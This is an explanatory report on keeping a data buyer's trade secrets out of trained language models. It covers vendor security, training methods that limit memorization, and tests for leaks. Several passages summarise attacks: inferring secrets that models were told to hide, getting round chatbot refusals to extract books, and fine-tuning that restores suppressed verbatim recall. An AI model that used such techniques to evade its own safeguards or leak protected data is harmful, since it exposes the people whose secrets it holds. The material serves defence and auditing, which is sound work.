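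**Separate storage for each client** keeps one stolen login from exposing several rival developers' data. Each client's files need their own access keys, since separate folders under one administrator's password offer little protection. A developer can also have contractors work on the developer's own platform, as many of Mercor's customers do. The developer then has to protect the files itself, and the vendor may still hold project instructions in its emails and chats.

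**Short retention** leaves less data to steal. Nearly three-quarters of the data that Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen was video interviews and identity documents. Once a vendor has checked a passport, it can often keep a note of the result and delete the scan, unless the law requires a copy. It can often delete work files after delivery too, since a fingerprint and the supplier's answers may be enough to trace them. A lawsuit suspends these deletions, as the argument over Ling's files shows.

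Software should enforce a rule of **no screenshots of other work**. A vendor can give contractors a remote desktop and record only what happens inside it, so that their own tabs and messages are never captured. For writing tasks, the vendor may not need screenshots, since it can judge the finished answer. If it does take screenshots, it should let contractors delete any that show something private, and it should erase the rest once it has settled the pay.

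**Contributor checks** make it harder for a saboteur to use a false or purchased identity. They also conflict with keeping data only briefly, because a vendor that repeatedly asks for passports and face videos builds up the collection that thieves want. Checking the work itself avoids some of this collection. A specialist can review a newcomer's first submissions closely, and a second person can check unusual submissions later. The vendor should also cap how many examples any one person contributes to a dataset. The 2025 experiments suggest making the cap a fixed number rather than a percentage, since 1% of a million examples is 10,000, far more than the attack needed.

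**Traceable batches** help when the other measures fail. If each example carries a code for its contributor and delivery date, a vendor that discovers a false account can find every example it submitted and warn the developers that received them. Developers need to keep the codes when they mix batches so that they can find the bad examples and leave them out of the next training run. Removing the examples' effect from a finished model is much harder. The list that links codes to real names is itself sensitive, so the vendor should store it apart from the data.

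## Training so that the model retains less

Even if the vendor and the developer never leak their copies of the coating procedure, a model trained on it may reveal the settings to a customer. The developer can lower that risk by changing how it trains the model, but it should first decide whether the model needs to learn the procedure at all. It could instead keep the procedure in a removable part of the model, or in a library that software searches when a user asks a question.

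### Weights, a removable module or a library

Training on the file is the hardest choice to reverse, but it lets the model use the file most freely. For example, a model that has learned from many coating procedures might diagnose a fault that none of them mentions.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model with parts that a developer can remove. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several small networks, called experts. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text. In their scheme, each data owner then trains a new expert on its own files, alongside a frozen copy of the public model. Every expert learns to work with that same public model, so a developer can combine experts from owners who never shared data. To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and the matching entry in the router.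 This removes the dataset's influence because no other part of the model learned from it.

Adding seven experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. A smaller version with three added experts scored 47.8, compared with 51.5 for an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data with twice the computation. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. The "closed" datasets were stand-ins such as news, code and Reddit posts, so the gain from a real company's files could be quite different.

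A module can also leak while it is in use. Shi and colleagues took the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations of each. The mathematics expert on its own reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.7% for the combined model and 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on them. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model.

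An expert can also only be removed as a whole. A coating company that trained its own expert could withdraw it. If a vendor pooled thousands of contractors' files in one expert, the developer would have to drop or retrain the whole expert to remove one engineer's procedure.

The library is the easiest to correct because the developer only has to delete the file. But two studies from 2026 found that a secret in a model's context, the text it receives while answering, can leak even if the model never writes it down.

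In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests for the number. The researchers then sent ordinary requests unrelated to the secret and trained small decoder models to infer the digits from the replies. With the best combination of prompt and decoder, they recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoders did no better than chance on numbers with four or more digits.

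The researchers think the leak comes from suppression. A model told to protect a number tends to avoid it, and a decoder can learn from what is missing. Stricter instructions can therefore backfire. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder identified about 5% of digits when the instruction was one line and 64% when it was a detailed confidentiality policy, compared with 10% for guessing.

Holtzman and West (2026) found something similar with words in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. They gave models a secret word, such as "violin", and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in a story, but a second model shown two stories could pick the one written with that word up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models did so to such an extent that the second model usually chose the wrong story, which also gives away information about the word.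 Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not leak the word, but the 70-billion version leaked it strongly. Short jokes didn't leak it, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was.

Neither method could extract a 12-page document. The attackers in the first study also had to know how many digits the secret had, and the instructions had to name the value to protect. But a curing temperature has only three digits, and an assistant might well have instructions not to disclose it. The developer should therefore have the software check the user's permissions before it retrieves the procedure, rather than rely on the model not to disclose a file it has already received.

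### Why models memorize

A model learning to predict the next token gains most from patterns that many documents share, because they improve many predictions. It can learn from other manuals that a temperature follows "Hold the panel at". Those manuals don't show that the temperature is 165, so the model can predict that number better only by memorizing it.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with invented files on job applicants. The model had to give each applicant's portal number, which a hidden rule computed from details in the file. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorized which number went with each applicant's name. A trade secret, such as a company's best settings, is more like the second case because its value depends on others not being able to derive it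 easily.

Rare secrets were especially exposed. The researchers mixed 20 files, each with a random four-digit number as its answer, into 2,000 ordinary training files. When they trained on the 20 files alone, the model stopped improving on unseen files after one pass. In the mixture, the ordinary files kept it improving for about ten passes, and it saw the 20 secrets again on each pass. Relative to a model that had not seen the secrets, the probability it gave them was 15 to 66 times higher after training on the mixture than after training on the 20 files alone. A work archive is similar, with a few valuable settings among thousands of routine messages.

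Repetition has a similar effect. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted book passages, invented biographies and test questions in the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They chose at random which texts to leave out and which to repeat, up to 256 times, to separate the effect of repetition from that of a text being easy to predict. When a biography appeared just 16 times in the data, an attacker who already had most of it could almost always infer the missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

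The same number of copies of the planted texts had less effect when the training set grew from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. The finished model no longer retained texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training.

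Developers tend to train on the records they buy in ways that make the model retain more. They use carefully chosen professional work in post-training, the last stage of training, and the datasets are small enough to go through several times. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that smaller fine-tuning sets and higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) both increased memorization. Higher rates did so even when the models had fitted the training data equally well.

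Evidence on whether larger models memorize more is mixed. In Hubble, the larger model memorized more at every level of repetition, and Xiong and colleagues list many earlier studies that agree. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in fine-tuning when they stopped each model at its validation minimum, the point at which it predicts unseen examples best. On student essays, a 1-billion-parameter model memorized more than smaller ones at the same learning rate but less when its rate was lower. On medical cases, larger models generally memorized more even at the validation minimum. The largest model in these fine-tuning comparisons had 1.4 billion parameters, so the lack of a consistent effect is weak evidence that today's much larger models are safe to fine-tune on secrets.

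### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Developers mostly use contractors' work in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a contractor's answer token by token, so it can memorize that answer in all the ways described above. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own attempts, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the contractor's wording.

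*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning left far weaker traces in the probabilities that the model gives to the reference answers, but it still changed the model's behaviour. Afterwards, the model solved 17.0% of the problems it had trained on and 8.8% of comparable ones it had not, whereas the gap before training was under one percentage point. The confidence interval for the new gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so its size is very uncertain. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds the evidence of exposure in how a model behaves on a prompt, not in how closely it fits a fixed answer.

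This is less reassuring for trade secrets than for prose. If an automatic grader rewards the model for arriving at 165 °C, the model can learn the temperature without seeing the engineer's sentence.

Studies also disagree about how much training data survives these stages. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) covers models trained in three successive stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning. According to Xiong and colleagues' summary, most of what the model memorized in fine-tuning survived the later stages, but there was little sign that it memorized data from those later stages. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models readily reproduce data from both supervised and reinforcement-learning stages. It counts outputs that match the training data in meaning,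 and estimates that counting only matching text would have missed at least nine-tenths of them. The difference in counting may explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also used different models and data.

Reinforcement learning can cause a model to reveal secrets from earlier training. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models on harmless facts with no personal information. Afterwards, the models gave out more of the email addresses they had already memorized. The increase was largest in the biggest of the three models, which had 671 billion parameters. A developer that tests for leaks after fine-tuning therefore needs to test again after the last stage of training.

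A newer method, on-policy distillation, combines the two kinds of training. A student model writes its own attempts, and a teacher model with access to the reference answer gives feedback on each token. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes an attack that uses the student to determine whether a particular record guided this feedback. The attack would help the coating company show that a developer used its file, but it would not reveal the temperatures to a competitor.

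In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalised as well as reinforcement learning (RL) when it had as many sampled attempts to learn from. The paper disputes the slogan in its title, which people sometimes use to sum up the difference between the two methods. The slogan is about whether a model can solve new problems, not whether it leaks records from its training data.

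### Removing duplicates and stopping early

Deduplication software looks for long strings that occur in more than one place and for documents that are nearly identical, then keeps one copy of each. Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained without this step produced ten times as much memorized text. Deduplication takes little computation compared with training, and it is especially important for work archives because every reply in an email thread may quote the whole conversation.

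Deduplication software misses a secret that staff have reworded, as well as code that does the same job in different text. Rewording may also make a secret easier to extract. Wei and colleagues trained one model on many paraphrases of each biography and another on exact copies. At high levels of repetition, an attacker who knew only a person's name extracted more from the 8-billion-parameter version of the paraphrase-trained model than from the one trained on copies. Removing duplicates also can't undo the effect of repeated passes. If a developer goes through a fine-tuning set ten times, the model trains on even a unique file ten times.

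Early stopping limits the number of passes through the training data. The developer sets some files aside, measures after each pass how well the model predicts them, and keeps the version that did best. This takes almost no extra effort and often saves computation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared stopping at the best point with training further, in 35 pairs of runs on the applicant files. On average, the model gave a secret from its training data 2.6 times the probability of an unseen one when they stopped at the best point, and 111.6 times when they kept training.

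But early stopping works least well for the details that most need protection. The developer decides when to stop based on the model's average performance across all the text, and a few oven temperatures hardly affect that average. In the student essays, the model's memorization of names and phone numbers rose from the start of training, well before the best stopping point. A lower learning rate and a larger dataset also helped, but no combination the researchers tried reduced the leak to the level expected by chance.

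### Skipping tokens and penalising memorized ones

Some methods change the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Goldfish loss leaves out a scattered subset of tokens, such as one in every eight, so the model is never trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce a passage, it is likely to get some of the skipped tokens wrong and diverge from the original. This method adds little computation and works well against long verbatim copying, but it chooses which tokens to skip without regard to their meaning. If a secret value such as the coating temperature isn't skipped, the model trains on it as usual.

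TRAP, the method that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose, tries to find the memorized tokens. The developer splits the training files at random into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. A reference model is as similar as possible to the main model but has not trained on the material in question. The developer then trains the main model on the other half and adds a penalty for each token:

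w × max(0, log p − log q − t)

Here p is the probability that the main model gives the correct token, q is the reference model's probability for it, t is a threshold and w sets the strength of the penalty. Both models can learn that a temperature follows "Hold the panel at", so those words incur no penalty. Only the main model was trained on the number 165, so it gives that number a higher probability than the reference model does, and the penalty applies without anyone having to label the secrets first. When w is 1, the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary training signal for such a token, and a higher w pushes the token's probability back down.

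The table gives results for a 70-million-parameter model fine-tuned on the essays. A memorization score of 0 means the tests could not tell personal details in the training essays from unseen ones, and 1 means they could do so perfectly. The model's prediction error was 3.91 before fine-tuning. LoRA, a common way to save memory during fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

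| Method | Prediction error on unseen essays | Worst memorization score |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish loss, skipping one token in eight | 3.51 | 0.62 |
| TRAP | 3.50 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 3.36 | 0.21 |
| TRAP with LoRA | 3.37 | 0.17 |
| Differential privacy (epsilon 8) | 3.73 | 0.17 |

On these essays, LoRA alone limited retention about as well as TRAP and predicted better. It did worse on the mixture with 20 rare secrets, where a 160-million-parameter model scored 0.51 with LoRA alone and 0.14 when the researchers added TRAP. The score with TRAP was close to the 0.11 of a model with no fine-tuning. On the essays, differential privacy kept less than half as much of the improvement in prediction as TRAP did.

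TRAP requires the developer to train a second model, and the main model learns from only half the files. TRAP also offers no guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

TRAP has two further problems with trade secrets. If emails about the coating temperature end up in both halves, both models learn it and the penalty never applies, so the developer should keep all of one company's files in the same half. The method also assumes that information found in only one record is not worth learning. That is usually true of a student's phone number, but the developer may have bought the coating procedure precisely for details that appear nowhere else, and TRAP would train the model not to learn them.

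### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these protections with a mathematical guarantee. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are the same except that one of them has an extra record. A training procedure M satisfies the guarantee if, for any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A result can be anything about the trained model, including whether it gives the right curing temperature. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

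To limit what the model retains from any one record, the developer calculates separately how each record would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise before updating the model. No single record can then change the weights much, and the noise hides most of the remaining effect.

Suppose ε is 2 and a model trained without the coating temperature would output it once in 1,000 answers. If one training record included the temperature, the model would output it at most about 7.4 times in 1,000, because e² is about 7.4.

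If the temperature appears in ten records, such as the procedure, a spreadsheet and eight emails, the guarantee is much weaker. It covers one record at a time, and the limits multiply, so for all ten records ε is 20 and the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by that factor gives a limit far above 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The model won't necessarily leak the temperature, but the developer can't cite the guarantee as a reason to think it won't.

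The definition of a record therefore matters as much as the value of ε. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). A 12-page procedure would fill roughly eight such sequences. A temperature stated once in it would get the full protection of an ε of 2, but a process that takes all 12 pages to understand would have an ε of about 16. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each repeat as a separate record.

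A developer can strengthen the differential privacy guarantee by removing duplicates before training. It can also treat all of a company's data as a single record, which suits trade secrets much better, but this requires more noise for the same ε, so the model learns less.

#### The loss in ability

When Google released VaultGemma, it was the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on the same mixture of data as an earlier Gemma model, using batches of about 518,000 sequences so that the noise added for privacy would average out. Google then prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages. VaultGemma did not reproduce the rest of any passage, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some.

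On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%. Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8%, and GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6.0%. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8%, Gemma 3 1B scored 71.3%, and GPT-2 scored 51.1%. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and checked each claim. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with an ε of 8. The model had scored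 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so private training taught it essentially nothing about these topics. The privately trained model wrote confident errors instead of leaving the facts out. In a coating assistant, such an error could be a wrong oven temperature that ruins the panels.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. For a trade secret, each recurrence in a separate record also weakens the privacy guarantee. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a model trained this way to learn the coating temperatures and still keep them secret. If the coating company's engineers need those temperatures, a library that only the engineers can search is a better place to store them.

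## Testing a trained model for leaked secrets

A developer that trained on the coating procedure anyway, or that gets the coating company's letter afterwards, will want to know whether the model can reveal the settings. It can check whether the model reproduces fake secrets planted in the data before training, or prompt the model with the opening of a real file. It can also estimate whether a particular file was in the training data, or test whether the model can convey the file's content in different words. The developer is much better placed to run these tests than the coating company because it has the files and can read the probability the model assigns to every token.

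### Planted canaries

A canary is a made-up string that the developer plants in the training data, such as "The oven code is 482913". No other document contains this number, so if the trained model finds it much likelier than other six-digit numbers, the model has memorized it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a score for this called exposure. The tester uses the model to calculate the probability of the sentence with every possible number in it, sorts the results and finds the canary's rank:

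exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A six-digit canary has a million possible values, so it scores about 19.9 bits if it ranks first and 1 bit if it ranks 500,000th. The lower score is about what to expect from a model that has learned nothing about the canary.

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of financial news. This canary ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. The test is especially useful for comparing training methods. When the researchers trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings, one memorized its canary far more strongly. Google used the test on Smart Compose, which suggests text as people write emails.

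Exposure measures rank, so even a canary that ranks first may not appear in the model's answers. The developer should also prompt the model and see what it writes.

It is harder to know how well a canary stands in for a real secret. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, studied this at OpenAI by fine-tuning models to rewrite rough email drafts, some of which contained a four-digit code. When the code appeared in the draft, the model learned to copy it and couldn't later recall it without the draft, even after extensive repetition. When the researchers removed the code from the draft but kept it in the target answer, the model could predict it only by associating it with details such as the sender's name, and later recall could then become reliable.

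A developer could train a model on the coating procedure with an exercise that supplies all 12 pages and asks for the oven temperature, which mostly teaches the model to look it up. An exercise that asks the same question without the pages teaches it the temperature itself. If the developer plants canaries only in the first kind of exercise, the test may find little leakage, but that result wouldn't apply to the second kind.

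A canary's score also depends on the other canaries in the training data. Canaries that appeared twice scored well above the baseline when the data also contained canaries repeated up to 64 times, but scored at the baseline when every canary appeared twice. Canaries near the end of training could also score higher than earlier ones that appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore advise against treating low risk under one test design as evidence of low risk under another.

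Developers also choose how to word their canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compares several kinds, including strings of random tokens and real emails from the energy company Enron. A developer that buys work archives would probably learn more from canaries that look like emails. But the developer has to plant canaries before training, so they won't help if the coating company's letter arrives after the model is finished.

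### Prompting with the start of a file

A developer can test a finished model by entering the first 50 tokens of a passage from a training file and checking whether the model continues with the next 50. Testers often try this only once per passage, with the model set to always choose the most likely next token. This setting gives the same result every time, but most chatbots choose partly at random among likely tokens, so their users see many different continuations.

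*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a memorized passage that a single deterministic attempt can miss. The model got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct 37th token second. The deterministic attempt used the top-ranked token instead and never returned to the passage. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

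If the chance of recovering a passage is p for each sample, the chance of recovering it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of continuing the coating procedure correctly. One attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts will recover the text at least once 63% of the time, and 3,000 will 95% of the time. The developer can calculate the 0.1% figure without generating all those attempts, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the real passage.

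Repeated sampling extracts much more real office email from a model than a single attempt does. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from Enron's emails, which were in the training data of the Pythia models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.3% of the passages in a single deterministic attempt and 9.04% when sampled as many times as needed. The 12-billion-parameter model reproduced 3.07% and 16.07%. Chance does not explain these matches, since with 500,000 samples per passage, 4.4% of the Enron passages had at least a 90% probability of appearing, compared with 0.3% of passages from emails the model had not trained on.

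A single attempt can also overstate the risk from ordinary users, who may ask only once or twice. Limiting how often anyone can repeat a question makes a 0.1% chance of a leak much harder to exploit, though an attacker with many accounts may get around the limit.

Tests that count only exact matches miss leaks that are nearly word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. The model Llama 2 70B had a 0.07% chance of reproducing the passage exactly and a 41% chance of reproducing it to within five small edits.

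A text comparison can overstate a leak when the secret is a number. If the model copies a sentence of the coating procedure but writes "156 °C" instead of "165 °C", the comparison will show an almost complete leak, even though the wrong temperature would mislead a competitor. The tester should therefore check the important settings separately from the wording.

### Books recovered from open and commercial models

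Much of the research on extraction uses novels, because copyright lawsuits depend partly on whether models contain them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how much the researchers could recover, in 50-token pieces, of the first Harry Potter novel and of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel.

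| Model | Book | Share recovered with at least a 50% chance per try | Share recovered with at least a 1% chance per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 43.26% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 4.40% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.26% | 0.34% |

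Cooper and colleagues found that the largest models had not memorized most of the books they tested, but Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly identical copy of the entire Harry Potter book when given only the first line of chapter one. Pythia 12B was trained on Harry Potter but retained almost none of it, so proving that a file was in the training data doesn't prove that the model can repeat it. An average over many files can also mislead, because it would hide a single book that the model had memorized.

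Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four chatbots the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied, but the researchers had to get round refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter.

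Those results are for the best-known book, but most of the experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that a Llama model had memorized heavily. All four chatbots date from 2025, so the percentages do not describe today's models.

Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. A model is extremely unlikely to produce that much of a particular book by chance, so such a passage is also strong evidence that the book was in the training data. The coating company could make the same argument if a chatbot recited a page of its procedure, but not if the chatbot only suggested 165 °C, because many ovens run at that temperature.

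### Fine-tuning that brings memorized text back

A chatbot that refuses to recite a text may still have it in its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages, as a writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. The prompts contained no passages from these books, but the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with the longest runs exceeding 460 words.

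Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of each book and never more than 26 words in a row. Fine-tuning it only on Haruki Murakami's novels made it reproduce passages from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well. Machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the fine-tuning has to use text that was already in the model's pretraining data.

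The 85–90% is not comparable with Ahmed and colleagues' figures, because Liu and colleagues counted any matching run of at least five words, across 100 samples for each excerpt. In the tests on unrelated authors, more than three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words. The long runs are much more convincing. In GPT-4o's output, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline*.

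Llama 3.1 405B shows the effect at each stage, because Meta released the model both before and after training it to act as an assistant. The original model reproduced up to 92% of a book by the same measure. The assistant version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami's writing raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so the assistant training had evidently suppressed the model's ability to reproduce the books without removing it.

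A developer that tests only the finished chatbot could miss a secret that a customer later exposes by accident while fine-tuning the model. If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, it should fine-tune a copy on harmless text and repeat the tests.

In *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, Tishler (2026), a trade-secret lawyer, applies the same finding to company documents. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own files might bring back another company's confidential material from pretraining. Tishler sees no reason why the mechanism wouldn't apply to business information. It may well apply, but fine-tuning can bring back only what the model has already memorized. Liu and colleagues found that the models reproduced popular books much more than obscure ones, with a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and the share they recovered. Readers don't post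 quotations from a confidential procedure as they do from a popular book, so models may be less likely to have memorized it.

### Credentials and private details in code models

Passwords and access keys are more like company secrets than novels are. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to write programs that handle personal data, and then tests for those programs. A test needs sample data, such as a customer's email address, and the models sometimes supplied details of real people. The researchers confirmed an average of 92.6 leaked details per model, including names, phone numbers and passwords.

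Ge and colleagues counted a detail as confirmed only if they found the same string in public code on GitHub and two of them judged it to be real. This excludes most invented details, but it also means the method cannot confirm a leak from a private archive. If a model had produced a password from a company's internal files, they would have found no match and left it out.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, tried to extract access keys using only the text that a model returns. They trained a local model to imitate the target's answers, searched the local model for possible keys and discarded those that looked invented. In their tests, this recovered up to 57.1% more keys than earlier methods, but the researchers had fine-tuned the target models on real keys. The tests therefore measure how well the attack works on a model that has memorized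 keys, and provide little evidence of how often commercial models memorize them.

Zhao and colleagues also report recovering keys, which they mask in the paper, from three deployed systems, including systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. This result is more worrying because it suggests that an attacker doesn't need access to a model's weights or probabilities. An attacker can also recognise a key by its fixed format, which an oven temperature lacks.

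### From a famous book to one internal document

Harry Potter appears many times in training data, in full copies, extracts and quotations, while the coating procedure might appear only once. *Sandman Slim* is the better comparison, though even that is a published novel anyone can buy. The book results suggest that a model would probably not reproduce the procedure if a developer put a single copy in a vast pretraining corpus.

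The risk is higher in post-training, where a developer may train on a small set of files several times. The Enron emails are ordinary office messages, and Pythia 12B could reproduce 16% of the passages, which suggests that other office emails could leak too. But emails repeat one another, and the Enron collection had been public for years, so an archive without copies elsewhere might leak less.

The length of the secret is a disadvantage for the coating company. Even if a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it has only about a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row right, so an outsider is unlikely to recover all 12 pages. But a temperature and a holding time are easier to recover because they take only a few tokens, and the rest of the document may be worth little to a competitor.

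Tests that prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a document measure something close to the worst case, such as a former employee who kept the first page, because an outsider normally doesn't have that text. The developer should also try questions that a customer might ask, since Liu and colleagues recovered long passages by describing their contents.

### Membership tests

A membership test estimates whether a particular file was in the training data, and it doesn't require the model to repeat the file. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the file, since models usually predict text from their training data better than comparable text from elsewhere.

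Comparable text is difficult to find. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model will predict "Mary had a little lamb" better than a string of random words, even if only the random words were in its training data. Similarly, a model may predict a routine coating procedure well simply because the procedure resembles hundreds of published ones.

A document that appears only once in a large corpus changes the model's predictions very little, and that change is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between documents. Parts of the document may also be in the corpus through other sources. If a coating procedure quotes a resin supplier's data sheet, the model may have learned those sentences from the supplier's website. Comparing the document with newer ones, which the model can't have trained on, introduces another error, because documents from different years differ in vocabulary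 and subject.

Suppose the coating company tests 10,000 internal files, ten of which were in a model's training data. A test that correctly flags six of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 500 false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged files would have been in the training data. The company could still use the results to decide which files to examine first, but they would be poor evidence in court.

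Canaries allow a fairer test because developers can choose at random which ones to plant and compare them with similar strings they left out. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes such a design for pretraining, with canaries of 1, 8 or 32 tokens that appear 1, 4 or 16 times. Membership tests should also work better on a small fine-tuning set that the model has trained on repeatedly, since each file then has more influence on the model.

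A correct positive result could matter a great deal in a lawsuit because it shows that the developer used the file, but it does not show that anyone can get the oven settings out of the model.

### Tests of function

All these tests look for particular text, so they could miss a model that reproduces what a piece of training code does but writes it differently. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) calls this functional memorization. In one of its examples, a function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. The model wrote a differently structured function that gave the same output on 80% of the inputs, and a text comparison did not flag it.

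The researchers, from Meta and Imperial College London, tested four open models: two sizes of OLMo-3, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. They took functions in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go from code that the models had trained on. Most code is routine, so they used a small language model to pick out functions with meaningful logic, such as business rules that an owner might want to protect. 7–10% of functions met this standard. The researchers kept 5,000 of these for each set of code, or fewer for Rust and Go.

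The researchers prompted each model with the function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs, along with some of the code before it. An AI coding agent then built a working environment for the original function and ran both the original and the model's version on the same ten inputs. The agent compared return values, error messages, changed files and anything else the functions did. The researchers counted two functions as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched.

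A capable model might write an equivalent function without having memorized anything, so the researchers gave the same prompt to a reference model, usually a version of the tested model from before it trained on the code. They counted a function as functionally memorized only if the tested model reproduced its behaviour in clearly different text and the reference model did not reproduce it. This control mattered because the reference model for the larger OLMo-3 already produced equivalent versions of up to 6.3% of the C functions.

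The share of functions that met all these conditions was 1.0–3.4% for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, 0.7–2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.3–0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. By comparison, the models memorized 0.3–1.0% of functions almost word for word.

Running the code and comparing its text flagged mostly different functions. For the larger OLMo-3 model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that execution had flagged. Of the functions that text comparison flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original, often because the two versions shared only comments or routine code. A developer that wants to protect private code needs both tests.

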